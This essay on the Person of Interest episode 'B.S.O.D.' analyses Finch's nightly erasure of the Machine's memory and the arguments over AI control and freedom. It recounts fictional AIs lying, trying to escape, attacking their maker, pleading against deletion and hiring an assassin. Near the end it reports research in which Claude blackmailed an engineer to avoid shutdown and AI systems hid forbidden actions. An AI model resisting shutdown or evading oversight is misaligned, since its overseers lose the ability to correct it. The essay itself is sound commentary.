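# "B.S.O.D." (Person of Interest, 2016): rebuilding the Machine and shaping its values

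## The episode, its characters and its plot

"B.S.O.D." is the first episode of the fifth and last season of *Person of Interest*, an American crime and science fiction television series that CBS broadcast from 2011 to 2016. Greg Plageman, one of the two producers who ran the series, wrote the episode with Tony Camerino, and Chris Fisher directed it. CBS first showed it on 3 May 2016. A programmer named Harold Finch tries to revive the Machine, an artificial intelligence he built, while scenes set in 2006 show him deciding to erase its memory every night. The story leads to arguments about whether erasing an AI's memory is a good way to keep it safe, and about how free an AI should be when its maker has to build it a second time.

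The title stands for "blue screen of death", the error screen Windows shows after a crash it cannot recover from. IMDb's *B.S.O.D* links the title to the Machine's precarious state at the end of the fourth season.

The fifth season has thirteen episodes, while each earlier season had 22 or 23. CBS aired them in seven weeks, often two a week, with the finale on 21 June. The writers probably only suspected that this season would be the last when they planned the premiere, although Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2016) assumes they planned it as the beginning of the end. Jonathan Nolan, who created the series and ran it with Plageman, said in TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015) that they did not mean to stop after a fifth season. Michael Emerson, who plays Finch, was still unsure when the eighth episode was in production. He said in Gizmodo's *How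 the Heck Will the Machine Gang Get Numbers* that the story needed some resolution "just in case this is the end". News that it was the end came in March 2016.

### The Machine, Samaritan and the team

In the series, Finch builds the Machine for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to find terrorists before they strike. It uses emails, phone calls, camera footage and financial records to predict both terrorist attacks and ordinary murders. The government considers the murders "irrelevant", as Finch explains in the first season's opening narration, quoted on IMDb. He decides to act on those himself. The Machine gives him only a Social Security number, usually through a pay phone, without indicating whether its owner will be the victim or the perpetrator. This restriction is one of several that Finch built into the Machine because he did not trust it.

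Finch is a reclusive billionaire who uses the names of birds as aliases. John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former soldier and CIA officer, does the dangerous part of the work for him. Root (Amy Acker) is a hacker and former contract killer. She came into the series as an enemy, obsessed with the Machine, and has since become the one person it speaks to directly. She thinks the limits Finch places on the Machine are a mistake, and rebuilding it restarts their argument about this. Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) is a New York homicide detective, once corrupt, who has helped the team for years without knowing that the Machine exists. A fifth member, Sameen Shaw, has been missing since Samaritan's people captured her.

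Two more characters appear, both only in the scenes from 2006. Nathan Ingram (Brett Cullen), Finch's best friend from university, was his partner in the project and handled its dealings with the government. He died in 2010 in a ferry bombing that officials arranged to keep the Machine secret. Grace Hendricks (Carrie Preston), Finch's fiancée, believes Finch died in the same bombing.

Samaritan, the rival system, began as a separate project at the National Security Agency, and a private intelligence company called Decima Technologies later got it running. The characters and producers describe both systems as artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI more intelligent than any human. Samaritan has none of the limits that Finch gave the Machine. Its operators can point it at a chosen target, and it removes people whom it classes as disruptive. Finch, Reese and Root have survived this long because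 of a trick from the end of the third season. As viewers recall in the discussion thread MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2016), the team planted servers among Samaritan's own, with code that makes it mistake seven particular people for harmless strangers.

By the end of the fourth season the trick is no longer enough. The Machine has hidden itself in the national power grid, but it reveals its location to save Finch and Root. Samaritan then floods the grid and drives the Machine back to a single electrical substation in Brooklyn. In the finale, "YHWH", the team arrives in time to save part of it, which Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* describes as the core heuristics, just enough information to rebuild from. Finch compresses this onto a briefcase full of memory chips, kept cool with bags of ice. In this form the Machine cannot process data or communicate. In the interview with TVLine,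 Nolan compared it to a strand of DNA from which the team would have to grow the organism back, and said the question for the next season was "Will it be the same Machine when you turn it back on?"

### The flight and the rebuild

"B.S.O.D." picks up the same night. Samaritan's agents have separated the three, and Reese has the briefcase. Finch loses his pursuers by tricking them onto a bus. In the morning he and Reese meet at a ferry on the East River, where there are no cameras. Finch balks at boarding, which Uproxx connects to the bombing that killed Ingram. He also wants to go back for Root, but Reese insists, and they cross.

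Their base is a disused subway station with a hidden entrance behind a vending machine. Gunfire during the escape has damaged the briefcase's battery, and the Machine will be lost if the power runs out, so they have little time. Doux Reviews compares the episode to a race to plug in a phone. Finch wants to work carefully, but Reese treats the job as a resuscitation, in which "sometimes you gotta crack a few ribs", and forces the briefcase open. Then he goes to look for Root.

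Root has a bullet wound in her arm, and after a car rams hers, she has to shoot at Samaritan's agents while hanging upside down in the wreck. On a subway train, Samaritan picks out passengers who are likely to act and sends notices to their phones. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Final Season Premiere Recap* reports that the notices identify her as an "enemy combatant". She fights the passengers off. The scene is the episode's clearest picture of a superintelligence without limits, because Samaritan can turn ordinary passengers into its soldiers.

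She goes to Bela Durchenko, a Russian hacker whose life she once saved, and asks him for a new identity. According to SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2016), the request is a cover, and she really wants his stock of old PlayStation 3 consoles. Bela sells her to Samaritan, whose agent shoots him anyway and lets slip that Samaritan is spreading spyware to personal computers around the world.

Meanwhile, Reese walks into the police precinct where he works as a detective under a false name, and Samaritan stops rating him as a threat. Viewers on MetaFilter attribute this to the planted servers, which they think take over once he is back in the role the servers were set up to protect. Reese finds out where Root is and gets her away from Bela's building, taking 300 consoles with them.

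While they are gone, Finch makes his first attempt to restore the Machine. It cannot run while compressed, and decompressing it takes far more memory than the briefcase holds. Finch rigs up a power supply and connects it. The Machine passes through the power cord and starts to decompress by itself on his workstation, which is much too small. He tries to pull the plug, the shock knocks him out, and the equipment catches fire.

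According to Eclipse Magazine, the words "I'm sorry I failed you" flicker on the screen as he lies there. The reviewer takes them as a sign that the Machine is becoming an independent being. The Machine may only be repeating itself, since it had already apologised to Finch in "YHWH" for failing him, according to the timeline on Person of Interest Wiki.

Bear, the team's dog, wakes Finch and brings him a fire extinguisher. The memory chips have burned and the battery is dead, and Finch concludes that he has lost the Machine. Root returns with Reese and thinks that a backup battery may still hold some charge. She plans to wire the consoles together into a supercomputer with enough room for the Machine to expand. (People have built real computing clusters out of PlayStation 3s.) Decompression starts, but the consoles overheat and circuits begin to fail. Reese runs up to the street, steals a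 tank of liquid nitrogen and uses it to cool the system.

When the decompression finishes, Finch asks, "Can you see me?" He had asked nearly the same question when he began training the Machine on 1 January 2002, as shown in a second-season flashback. For a few seconds nothing happens. Then an empty command prompt opens on the screen, and the episode ends with a long run of code as the Machine reboots.

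The restored Machine has responded, but neither the characters nor the audience can yet tell from the code on the screen whether it remembers anything, works properly or still cares about the people it used to protect. RazorFine's *Person of Interest* and the introduction to TV Insider's interview with the producers, *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Premiere’s Format Twist, Machine Drama*, also describe its condition as uncertain. The story stops at this point partly because of how it was divided. Fisher told Gizmodo that he shot the season's opening as a two-part premiere, working on both episodes at the same time, and the second part, "SNAFU", followed on 9 May. On the day of the first broadcast, Emerson told Roffman (2016), in *PERSON OF INTEREST*, that the Machine "doesn't come back right". He was describing later episodes, however, and "B.S.O.D." itself tests the rebuilt Machine only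 with Finch's one question.

In a separate plot, internal affairs and the FBI question Fusco about the shooting of two crime bosses, Elias and Dominic. He rightly blames a sniper. The questioning ends when an FBI agent working for Samaritan declares that Fusco shot Dominic in self-defence and gets him a commendation. Fusco keeps investigating and finds a shell casing on the roof the sniper fired from. He then learns that the internal affairs detective who had doubted the official account has died of a heart attack.

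### Root's voice-over and the scenes from 2006

A short prologue, set later than the rest of the episode, precedes all of this. A telephone rings twice over a black screen, and Root's voice tells whoever is listening that they are alone. The camera moves through the subway base, where the floor is scorched, the furniture and train are gone, and a hole has been broken through a brick wall into the tunnel behind it. Root does not know whether any of the team survived. "Did we win? Did we lose?" she asks, as IMDb quotes her, and she is no longer sure what victory would mean. She then promises to tell the listener who "we" were, who "you" are, "and how we fought back".

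Nolan and Plageman confirmed to TV Insider that the scene takes place in the future, and Plageman said he had never quite seen a season begin with the end. Viewers therefore watch the rescue of the Machine knowing that the base will fall and that the team may not survive the season. It is less clear whom Root is talking to. Tell-Tale TV's *Person of Interest Review* guessed that it was the viewer, or perhaps the Machine.

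The last episode, "return 0", shows that the second guess was nearly right. By then Root is dead and the Machine has adopted her voice. According to Person of Interest Wiki, as the Machine shuts down it leaves a message on a recorder in the subway for a copy of itself that will start up later. The speech about who "you" are is the Machine telling that successor what it is. Nothing in "B.S.O.D." reveals this, and a viewer in May 2016 had good reason to think the voice was Root's own.

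The scenes from 2006 are more conventional flashbacks, but they look different from earlier ones. Flashbacks in the series used to open with a timeline running back to a date, and some were shown as the Machine's own recordings, with coloured boxes around the people in them. The past often had a blue tint as well. In "B.S.O.D." the dates and the Machine's view are gone, and the tint appears only briefly. The reviewer at Doux Reviews linked the change to the Machine being out of action but still wondered about the reasons for it. A reader replied that the series' creators had explained the old flashbacks as the Machine going back over its stored footage, which it cannot do while switched off. This account of the creators' explanation is second-hand, but it fits the plot, in which the Machine is down until the final minute.

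A recap by Nerdophiles (2016) shows where the episode's three flashbacks fall in the plot. The first comes just after Finch sees the bullet damage to the briefcase, and in it he tells Ingram what he fears from the Machine. The second comes after Reese has left Finch alone with the repair. In it, Finch asks Grace for advice, pretending that his problem is an employee. The third comes during the fire, while Finch lies unconscious in the subway, and returns to the midnight in 2006 when he erased the Machine's memories for the first time. When he wakes, he believes that he has destroyed what was left of the Machine.

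## Finch's decision to erase the Machine's memory every night

In 2006 the Machine is still with Finch and Ingram, three years before they ship it to the government. In the first of the three scenes, the Machine asks Finch whether he has had his green tea, which seems to amuse him, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Harold Finch*. Then it brings up his father, who died 25 years earlier to the day. Finch tells Ingram that its growing intelligence is "a little unsettling". "Spoken like a true parent," Ingram replies, in the exchange Doux Reviews quotes. Finch wants to delete the Machine's memories every midnight. Ingram thinks this would be cruel and compares it to killing the Machine, but he cannot change Finch's mind.

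In the second scene, Finch tells Grace, who knows nothing about the Machine, that he may have to let go an employee with "boundary issues". She advises him to follow his "good heart". His story leaves out what makes the decision hard, which is that he would be erasing the Machine's memory and is trying to prevent the end of the human race. Finch does not realise that the Machine is listening, or that it has worked out that it is the employee.

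In the third scene, shortly before midnight, the Machine asks Finch in text on a screen what death is. It has found the code and knows what the code will do. It asks how it will learn from its mistakes, continue to grow and remember him. The questions pain Finch, but they also strengthen his belief that the Machine has become too human, and he runs the code. He immediately says "No, wait!" and tries to undo it. The Machine says hello and asks whether he is its administrator. Finch regrets running the code, but he leaves it in place for years.

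### Finch's argument

Finch gives Ingram most of his reasons in the first scene. He says, as quoted by Eclipse Magazine, that a computer that thinks "100,000 times faster than the smartest human" is a possible danger for that reason alone. Once it overtook people, it would be "foolish to think we had the means to control it". Plageman told TV Insider that this was Finch's "Oppenheimer dilemma", after the physicist who directed the building of the atomic bomb. The dilemma was how Finch could release something more intelligent than people without making sure that a person stayed in control.

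Finch never puts his reasons in order. The following is a reconstruction:

1. An unrestrained AI, far more intelligent than people, might come to see them as a threat.
2. If it did, the result could be human extinction.
3. Lasting memory is what would let the Machine develop that far.
4. Humanity cannot afford a risk of extinction.
5. Therefore the Machine's memory must go.

Finch has good reason to believe that an AI might turn on people. The Machine is his 43rd version, and flashbacks to 2001 in the fourth-season episode "Prophets" show how some of the earlier ones behaved. One lied to him about who had added a line to its code. Another tried to escape through Ingram's laptop. A third overheated a server to set off the fire suppression system, which would have suffocated him, and Finch concluded that he had simply been an obstacle to its goal. An AI may therefore harm people even when it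 doesn't see them as a threat, so the danger is wider than Finch suggests to Ingram.

The 43rd version, however, has asked about his tea and remembered a sad anniversary. Finch could reply that an AI's friendliness while he can still switch it off is weak evidence of how it will behave when he can't. That is a serious point, but it applies to every AI, so if Finch relies on it alone, nothing the Machine does could count in its favour.

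It is harder to judge whether a hostile AI would cause extinction, because it would need a way to act as well as the ability to think quickly. Samaritan turns the subway passengers against Root, which shows how a system without a body could get people to act for it, though this is a long way from killing everyone. Finch says only that extinction "could" follow, which is easy to accept but leaves open how likely it is.

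The weakest premise is that erasing the Machine's memory every night was an effective safeguard. Erasure would make it hard for an AI to carry out a week-long plan and would stop it from holding a grudge. But according to PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, each of the earlier versions tried to deceive or kill Finch within hours of coming online, so a nightly erasure would often have come too late. Finch's own figure raises a similar problem. A computer that thinks 100,000 times faster than a person gets through about 270 years of human thought in a day. He was talking about superintelligence in general, and the Machine of 2006 may have been much slower, but if speed is the danger, a day is a long time between erasures. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* reported that an earlier episode, "Zero Day", had also shown the safeguard failing.

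According to Person of Interest Wiki, Finch told Ingram that letting the Machine evolve beyond its code was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". If extinction is at stake, almost any other harm looks small, including cruelty to the Machine. But this argument supports Finch only if the erasure lowers the total risk. As Ingram recognizes in 2006, a safeguard that weakens the Machine could raise the risk from some other AI.

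### Ingram's objections

Ingram tells Finch that the Machine can do good things, according to TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 1*. The best reply is that most of the good survives the erasure. The Machine restores itself in 1.618 seconds and keeps its core code and the "relevant" numbers, which concern terrorism, so it can still do the job the government wants.

The nightly erasure also deletes the "irrelevant" numbers. Person of Interest Wiki traces this deletion to the same decision in 2006. In a scene set a year later, Ingram confronts Finch about it, and Finch answers that they built the Machine to save "everyone", not "someone". After the ferry bombing in 2010, Finch discovers that the Machine had produced Ingram's number. Seconds later, at midnight, the erasure clears the list. Finch could have erased the Machine's memories of its own life and kept this list, so the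 loss of the numbers is a stronger objection to how he designed the safeguard than to having one.

Ingram also asks whether Finch is willing to risk someone else building an ASI. SpoilerTV called this a fair point and perhaps the only new argument in a debate that Finch and Root had already had. Finch can accept it and still erase the Machine's memory, because the risk that others may build a dangerous AI is a reason to build a safe one first, and Finch thinks the erasure helps make his safe.

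Ingram's best answer would be that a restrained AI may lose to an unrestrained one. Much in the series supports him. In the third-season episode "Lethe", which MetaFilter recaps, Finch meets Arthur Claypool, a university friend who designed Samaritan. Claypool says the government shut his project down in 2005, a few weeks before he would have finished it. A rival had therefore nearly been built by the time Ingram raised the possibility, though Finch did not learn this until 2013.

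### The Machine's three questions

The Machine's objections differ from Ingram's and from one another. When it asks how it will learn from its mistakes, it raises a safety concern that Finch should want answered as much as the Machine does. An AI that forgets a false alarm may raise the same one the next day. In 2006 Finch can correct such errors himself. This becomes much harder after the Machine goes to the government, because he has designed it so that, except during a cyberattack, nobody can alter it without physical access to its hardware. The Machine can repair and update its own code, so it might be able to save a lesson there before midnight, but then it would be developing without supervision, which Finch wanted to stop.

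The essay *And how will I remember you?*, on the blog Cathy Leaves (2016), finds a contradiction in Finch's decision. He believes that people mostly mean well and need room to learn and change, yet he denies the Machine that room. But he has a reason to treat the Machine differently, because a superintelligence's mistakes might put everybody at risk, which one person's seldom do.

Finch has no comforting answer to the question about growth, because he erases the Machine's memory to stop it growing. Whether this wrongs the Machine depends on whether it has interests to harm. PopMatters argues that the series goes out of its way to present the Machine as alive and capable of suffering, and describes Finch's treatment of it as abuse.

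The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest gets back to basics but fails to transcend them* is more suspicious. Its reviewer thinks the Machine will do whatever it takes to survive and "knows which of Finch's buttons to press". The scene allows for both readings. SpoilerTV points out that an earlier version overwrote Finch's deletion code, whereas this one only asks whether he really wants to go ahead. That may be a sign of trust. It may also be a tactic, since Finch unplugged the version that resisted, and an AI that understood him would know that pleading was more likely to work. Even if the Machine is manipulating him, it could still have something to lose, since people also choose their words carefully when they plead for their lives.

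When the Machine asks how it will remember Finch, it is asking about their relationship. The question does not contradict any of his premises, but it seems to affect him most. As soon as the code has run, he is desperate for the Machine to recognise him. Finch had also spent years teaching the Machine to care about people. If its attachment to particular people helps keep it from doing harm, he is deleting one safeguard to install another.

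### The dementia of Finch's father

Finch had already seen his father forget him. "Lethe" shows Finch as a boy in Iowa, where his father misplaces a wrench while they are repairing a truck. By 1971 Finch has built a simple computer memory in the kitchen to remember things for his father. He promises to make a machine that can think and that will hold all his father's memories, and his father tells him that not everything broken can be fixed. In 1979 a state trooper finds his father wandering the roads after dark in near-freezing weather. Finch later packs his father's things for a care home. In the next episode, "Aletheia", as MetaFilter recounts, he tells his father to think of the memory device as a friend that will look after him one day. When Finch visits in October 1980, his father no longer knows who Finch is.

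Finch's first idea for a thinking machine was therefore a cure for forgetting, but in 2006 he erases the memory of the one he built. Uproxx called the link to his father a "gut punch" and took it as a reminder that Finch had not at first understood that he was creating a life, with the responsibilities this brings.

Eclipse Magazine reports that for Finch, his father really died when Alzheimer's disease took the last of his memories, years before his body died. By that standard, Finch's safeguard kills the Machine every night, and he cannot dismiss Ingram's comparison with killing as sentimental. Root makes the same accusation in "Zero Day": "You killed it every night." The accusation does not make an unrestrained AI any less dangerous, which is the reason Finch erases its memory.

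The comparison with dementia is limited because Finch's father gradually lost his ability to look after himself along with his memories, whereas the Machine loses its memories all at once and then works as well as before. It is more like a person with amnesia who cannot remember yesterday but can still talk, do a job and be kind to strangers.

### What the erasure removes

People often use "memory" to mean three different things. Remembered events are particular things that happened, such as a conversation about green tea. Learned skills are abilities, such as recognising a face or predicting a murder. Values are what the Machine tries to bring about and what it refuses to do, such as treating some people's lives as worth more than others'. Someone can forget every reading lesson and still be able to read, and they may also be able to forget how they learned to be honest and still be honest.

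The nightly erasure clearly removes the Machine's memories of events. It leaves skills largely alone, since the Machine can greet Finch straight away and goes on predicting crimes for years. The episode is less clear about values. According to Nerdophiles, the core code survives while the memories of Finch and other people are gone, so any values in the core code should survive too. In a scene set in 2003, Finch had taught the Machine that people are not chess pieces to be sacrificed, and asked it to remember this "if you remember nothing else". According to TV Obsessive, the Machine took the lesson to heart. If so, the lesson must have outlasted the Machine's memory of the afternoon Finch taught it, but "B.S.O.D." does not explain how.

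Present-day language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, show that this kind of separation is possible. A model that starts a new conversation with no record of the last one still has the language, knowledge and habits of behaviour it learned in training.

This weakens Finch's case. If an AI has bad values in its core code, it will still have them after each night's erasure. Erasing its memory limits how much it can learn and how far ahead it can plan, but does not make it care more about people. But the Machine's good values may also be less at risk than its protest suggests, because it could forget its mistakes and still want to avoid repeating them.

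Loyalty to a particular person is harder to preserve, because it requires knowing who that person is. After midnight the Machine still knows that it should have an administrator, but has to ask whether Finch is the one. Tell-Tale TV says its need to protect him outlasts the memory, and later seasons support this. But the Machine had cameras everywhere and a whole day to watch him, so it could instead have learned to care about him again.

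### Finch's later doubt

In the episode's present, with the Machine dying in a briefcase, Finch tells Reese that if he had known what they would be up against, "I might have handled things differently". Doux Reviews interprets this as Finch wondering whether the Machine could have defended itself better against Samaritan without the erasure. Mark Watches goes further, saying Finch now understands he made a mistake. SciFiEmpire's *Person Of Interest S5Ep01 B.S.O.D. Review* says the decision may have been sound but left the Machine at a disadvantage.

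That last view most closely fits what Finch says. He is judging the decision by what he knows now, and he did not know about Samaritan in 2006. But Ingram had warned him that a rival might appear, so a rival was foreseeable.

It is also unclear how much the erasure contributed to the Machine's defeat. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the erasure stopped at the end of the second season, in 2013, about two years before Samaritan forced the Machine into the briefcase. However, the same wiki's page on the Machine implies that some nightly deletion continued until the rebuild. If the erasure did stop in 2013, the Machine had its memory throughout its war with Samaritan but lacked seven years of earlier experience. Samaritan also had advantages unrelated to memory, including operators willing to kill for it. Finch still blames himself, and before he restarts the Machine he swears not to repeat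 the mistake.

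## How free the rebuilt Machine should be, and where its values come from

Finch has sworn not to repeat his mistake, but he still has to decide which limits to build into the Machine this time. Root wants none. In dialogue that Doux Reviews quotes, she tells him that he built "something better than us", superior in intellect and morals, and adds, "You weren't comfortable with that." When Finch asks how anyone could be, Root says she is, because the Machine is "a reflection of you."

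She gives Finch two reasons to trust the Machine, that it is good and that it got its goodness from him. These are hard to reconcile, because a reflection should be no better than the original, and she has just called the Machine better than any human. She may mean that it learned Finch's principles and follows them more reliably than he does.

### Root's case for removing the limits

Root never sets out her whole case in "B.S.O.D.", but her lines here, the earlier seasons and the producers' interviews supply the parts:

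1. The Machine has proved that it is good.
2. Finch's limits make it lose to Samaritan.
3. If Samaritan wins, the limits will protect nobody.
4. So Finch should rebuild the Machine without them.

The Machine has a good record. It has helped save people for years, and it gave away its hiding place to rescue Finch and Root. It had also left the government's control in 2013 and moved itself into the power grid, so Root can argue that it has already had considerable freedom and used it well. However, according to Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine set up a company to install its equipment on the power lines and forbade the staff to look inside the boxes. One man looked inside and later disappeared, and it is unclear what happened to him.

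It is harder to show that the limits are why the Machine is losing. Later in the season, in "ShotSeeker", small copies of the two systems fight in simulations, and the Machine's copy loses more than 10 billion times. By then Finch has let the Machine keep its memories, so the nightly erasure alone can hardly explain the defeats. The Machine's excuse is that it knew the fights weren't real. Root later writes new defences for it, which suggests she doesn't think lifting the limits is enough.

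Her third premise is true, but her conclusion does not follow from it. Even if limits are useless in a world that Samaritan rules, Finch could remove only the ones that weaken the Machine in a fight. Some of the others guard against people misusing the Machine, which remains a danger however good the Machine is. In Air & Space Magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, one of the series' makers explains that they made the Machine a black box, a system nobody can look into, to stop anyone using it for corrupt purposes such as getting rid of political rivals.

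### Finch's replies

There is a serious objection behind Finch's question, "How could anyone be?" If the Machine behaves better than people by standards they share, they can judge it case by case. If it understands morality better than they do, some of its right decisions will look wrong to them, and they will have no way to tell these from real mistakes. Root could answer that we can't see into other people's minds either, and that we trust them based on their record. But people can usually stop a trusted person who turns out to be bad, and they may not be able to stop a superintelligence.

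He could also point out that Root's argument works against any safeguard. If the limits on memory have to go because Samaritan has none, then so does a rule against killing bystanders, which Samaritan also lacks. Samaritan's operators could make the same argument about the Machine, and each side would keep giving up safeguards for fear of the other.

Root's best defence is that the emergency is real, which is a good reason to accept more risk than usual. Samaritan is hunting the team and has just turned a train full of passengers against her. She would still need to say which limits on the Machine the team can't survive keeping, and how Finch could restore those limits after the war if the Machine objected.

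### Safe to free, or owed freedom?

Greg Plageman, who co-wrote the episode, said the quarrel was mainly about trust and control. He told TV Insider that Samaritan never had Finch's "Oppenheimer dilemma", so it is never clear whether Samaritan minds killing bystanders. That is a point in favour of limits. But he also wondered whether Finch would give the rebuilt Machine "a fighting chance", and in The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world* (2016) he asked what the point would be of putting the same limiter on it "all over again". He told Gizmodo Australia the same year that there was "no alternative" and that Finch had come to realise this. His reasons are practical, since the team is losing.

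In the same interview with Gizmodo Australia, Jonathan Nolan, the series' creator, said that people think of artificial minds first as property. He found it strange that every conversation about AI begins with chains, when the West had spent more than 200 years establishing that intelligent beings have rights. He partly blamed Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, although Asimov had meant them as a starting point for drama and wrote many stories about how they fail. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless this would cause such harm, and may protect itself only when neither duty forbids it. Nolan said that the laws "establish a hierarchy of value" in which an AI is worth less than a human.

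The duty to obey ranks Asimov's robots below humans. Any human could order a robot to destroy itself, and no human owes the robot anything in return. The ban on harming people does not rank anyone, because people live under one too. Nolan sees the argument between Root and Finch as one about self-determination, and about whether we ought to treat artificial minds as we treat human ones.

Whether the Machine is safe to free and whether anyone owes it freedom are separate questions that can have different answers. The first depends on what it would do, and the second on whether it has interests of its own, such as an interest in remembering its life. A pocket calculator is safe, but nobody owes it anything. Someone with a dangerous infection has done nothing wrong and has a right to freedom, but doctors may still have to isolate them for a while.

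Finch could therefore accept everything Nolan says and still keep some limits, if he chose the mildest ones that worked and lifted them once the danger had passed. The nightly erasure would probably fail that test, because it was so severe and he left it running for years.

Root's case for freeing the Machine looks different too if the question is what people owe it. The Machine's moral superiority is evidence that it is safe, but it has little to do with what the Machine is owed, since cruel people also have rights. Root also wants to free it partly so that it can win a war for her side, not just so that it can choose its own life. Nobody in "B.S.O.D." asks the Machine what it wants, and it couldn't have answered until the last few seconds.

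### Is the Machine a reflection of Finch?

If an AI took its values from its maker, Samaritan ought to be fairly decent, because its designer, Finch's friend Arthur Claypool, seems to have meant no more harm than Finch did. Claypool also used a similar method. According to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, Samaritan came to life after Claypool had repeatedly erased its memories, much as the Machine did under Finch.

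Root could say that Samaritan instead reflects the people who got it running. John Greer, who runs Decima Technologies, fits this explanation well. In that interview, Plageman described him as a man who thinks nations are out of date and cares only about information and money. But if so, an AI takes after whoever directs it, and the Machine might become worse if someone else directed it.

Root's comfort with the Machine is not evidence that the Machine is good, because Greer is just as comfortable with Samaritan. Greer and Root were both preaching loyalty to "a greater god", Plageman told The A.V. Club, "only they were different machines". In ".exe", the second-to-last episode, the Machine simulates a world in which Finch never built it, and in that world Root works for Samaritan.

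Finch's failures are a bigger problem for her claim. Only one of his 43 versions of the Machine learned to care, according to the Person of Interest Wiki. The three failures shown in "Prophets" all date from the last months of 2001. The third tries to suffocate him on 31 December. Finch then tells Ingram he needs to show the Machine how to care, and he starts training the successful version the next day.

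All 43 versions of the Machine had the same maker, so a good maker was not enough. At the end of "Prophets", Root again says that the difference between the Machine and Samaritan is Finch. Her claim is more convincing if she means what Finch taught the Machine. But he was also deleting every version he caught misbehaving, which would leave him with either a good AI or one that had learned not to get caught.

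"If-Then-Else" is better evidence of Finch's teaching because it shows both a lesson and what the Machine does with it more than a decade later. In 2003, Finch plays chess with the Machine in a park, and it learns to search through possible moves. Once it wins regularly, he tells it that he doesn't enjoy the game. He explains that chess comes from a cynical and unequal age, and that nobody should assign values to people and sacrifice them like pieces.

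In the episode's present, Samaritan's people have trapped the team inside the stock exchange, and the Machine searches for a way out as it would search for a chess move. It rejects its first two plans because Finch dies in one simulation and Reese and Root die in the other. In the third, the team stays together and takes over the security room without violence, while Shaw talks a man on a train out of setting off a bomb. This plan gives them only a 2.07 per cent chance of escaping, but the Machine chooses it because time is running out. Shaw then arrives with explosives, which raises the odds to 22.48 per cent. When the lift won't move, she leaves it to press an override button, and Samaritan's people shoot and capture her.

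The Machine keeps looking for a plan in which everyone might live, rather than the smallest sacrifice that would save the stock market. Shaw herself decides to give up her safety. Finch's lesson that people are not pieces in a game seems to have worked, although the Machine also had selfish reasons to keep the team alive, because they are its main protection against Samaritan.

### The test in "SNAFU"

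The rebuilt Machine's first real test, in the next episode, goes badly. About two months after the Machine went down, it mistakes Root for Fusco and Reese for Finch, according to TVmaze's *SNAFU Recap*. Reese and Finch steal more processors for it. As they put on masks for the burglary, Reese asks how Finch taught the Machine to be good, and Finch says he did it by example.

With the new processors, the Machine can recognise faces, but it produces 30 numbers at once. One belongs to a teenager who phoned in a bomb threat to get out of a maths test, and another to an actor who shoots someone in a play. Others belong to fictional characters and dead people.

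Finch and Root realise that the Machine isn't taking context into account, so they ask it to examine their past and Reese's. It finds the people they have shot, and the burglary, and labels all three as threats. It locks Finch and Root in the subway carriage that houses it. When Root suggests restarting it in safe mode, it sends painful feedback through the implant in her ear. It also hires an assassin to kill Reese.

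Most of the Machine's facts are right. Root was a contract killer, and the Machine links Reese to 62 deaths and disappearances. But it has lost the order of events. Person of Interest Wiki's *SNAFU* explains that the Machine experiences everything it has recorded as happening now. It sees Root's murders without the years in which she changed, and it keeps reliving the 42 times Finch shut down an earlier version.

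Finch's teaching is partly to blame, because he had taught the Machine to separate bad people from good ones. That rule was too simple, and the Machine, lacking any context, applied it to Finch himself. When it plays the lesson back to him, he admits that he was wrong and that there are "no heroes; no villains", only people doing their best.

Finch anaesthetises Root, at her suggestion, so that the Machine can't use her pain against him. Then he gets past its lockout and asks it what day it is. Once he understands the problem, he shows it the people the team has saved, one after another, ending with Grace, and tells it that saving lives is "a pure good". The rescues give the Machine a sequence in time and remind it why the team used violence. It recognises Finch and apologises. But it has paid the assassin in advance and can't call her off, so Reese has to disarm her.

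Root can fairly point out that Finch changed the Machine's mind with evidence and argument, without adding any new limit. But the good record she relied on dated from before the Machine was damaged, and the rebuilt Machine nearly killed Reese before anyone could correct it. Before Root connected it to the government's surveillance feeds, Finch had tested whether it could recognise faces but not how it would judge people. Releasing it more slowly would have been safer, whatever Finch decided about permanent limits.

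Without its memories, the Machine would have had no grudge over the 42 shutdowns, but Finch would have had no shared past to appeal to.

The team makes a mistake too. One of the 30 numbers belongs to Jeff Blackwell, a former convict who seems to have reformed, and Reese dismisses him as another false alarm. At the end of the episode Samaritan's people recruit Blackwell, and eight episodes later he fires the shot that kills Root. The Machine may just have been lucky, but nobody recognised an important warning among its many errors, which is the difficulty Finch raised about checking a mind that sees more than you do.

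Developers of real AI systems also have to decide how much to rely on teaching and how much on restrictions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training it on examples in which an AI resisted temptation cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Finch's chess lesson also gave reasons, so it is closer to the second kind of training. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and carried over better to other situations. Even so, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other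 AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His team at Anthropic is developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their training methods are not enough and call for aggressive monitoring as well. Monitoring is milder than Finch's safeguard, which took away the Machine's memory.

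### What Finch decides

At the end of "SNAFU", Finch agrees to leave the Machine as an "open system" for now. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the team can now question it directly, and it keeps its memories and the irrelevant numbers. Finch has therefore given up the nightly erasure but not all limits, and he closes the system again later in the season. Root writes code that would let the Machine defend itself against Samaritan and tells Finch only later, but she designs it to work only with his permission. This is a large concession from Root, who wanted no limits, because it leaves a person in control.

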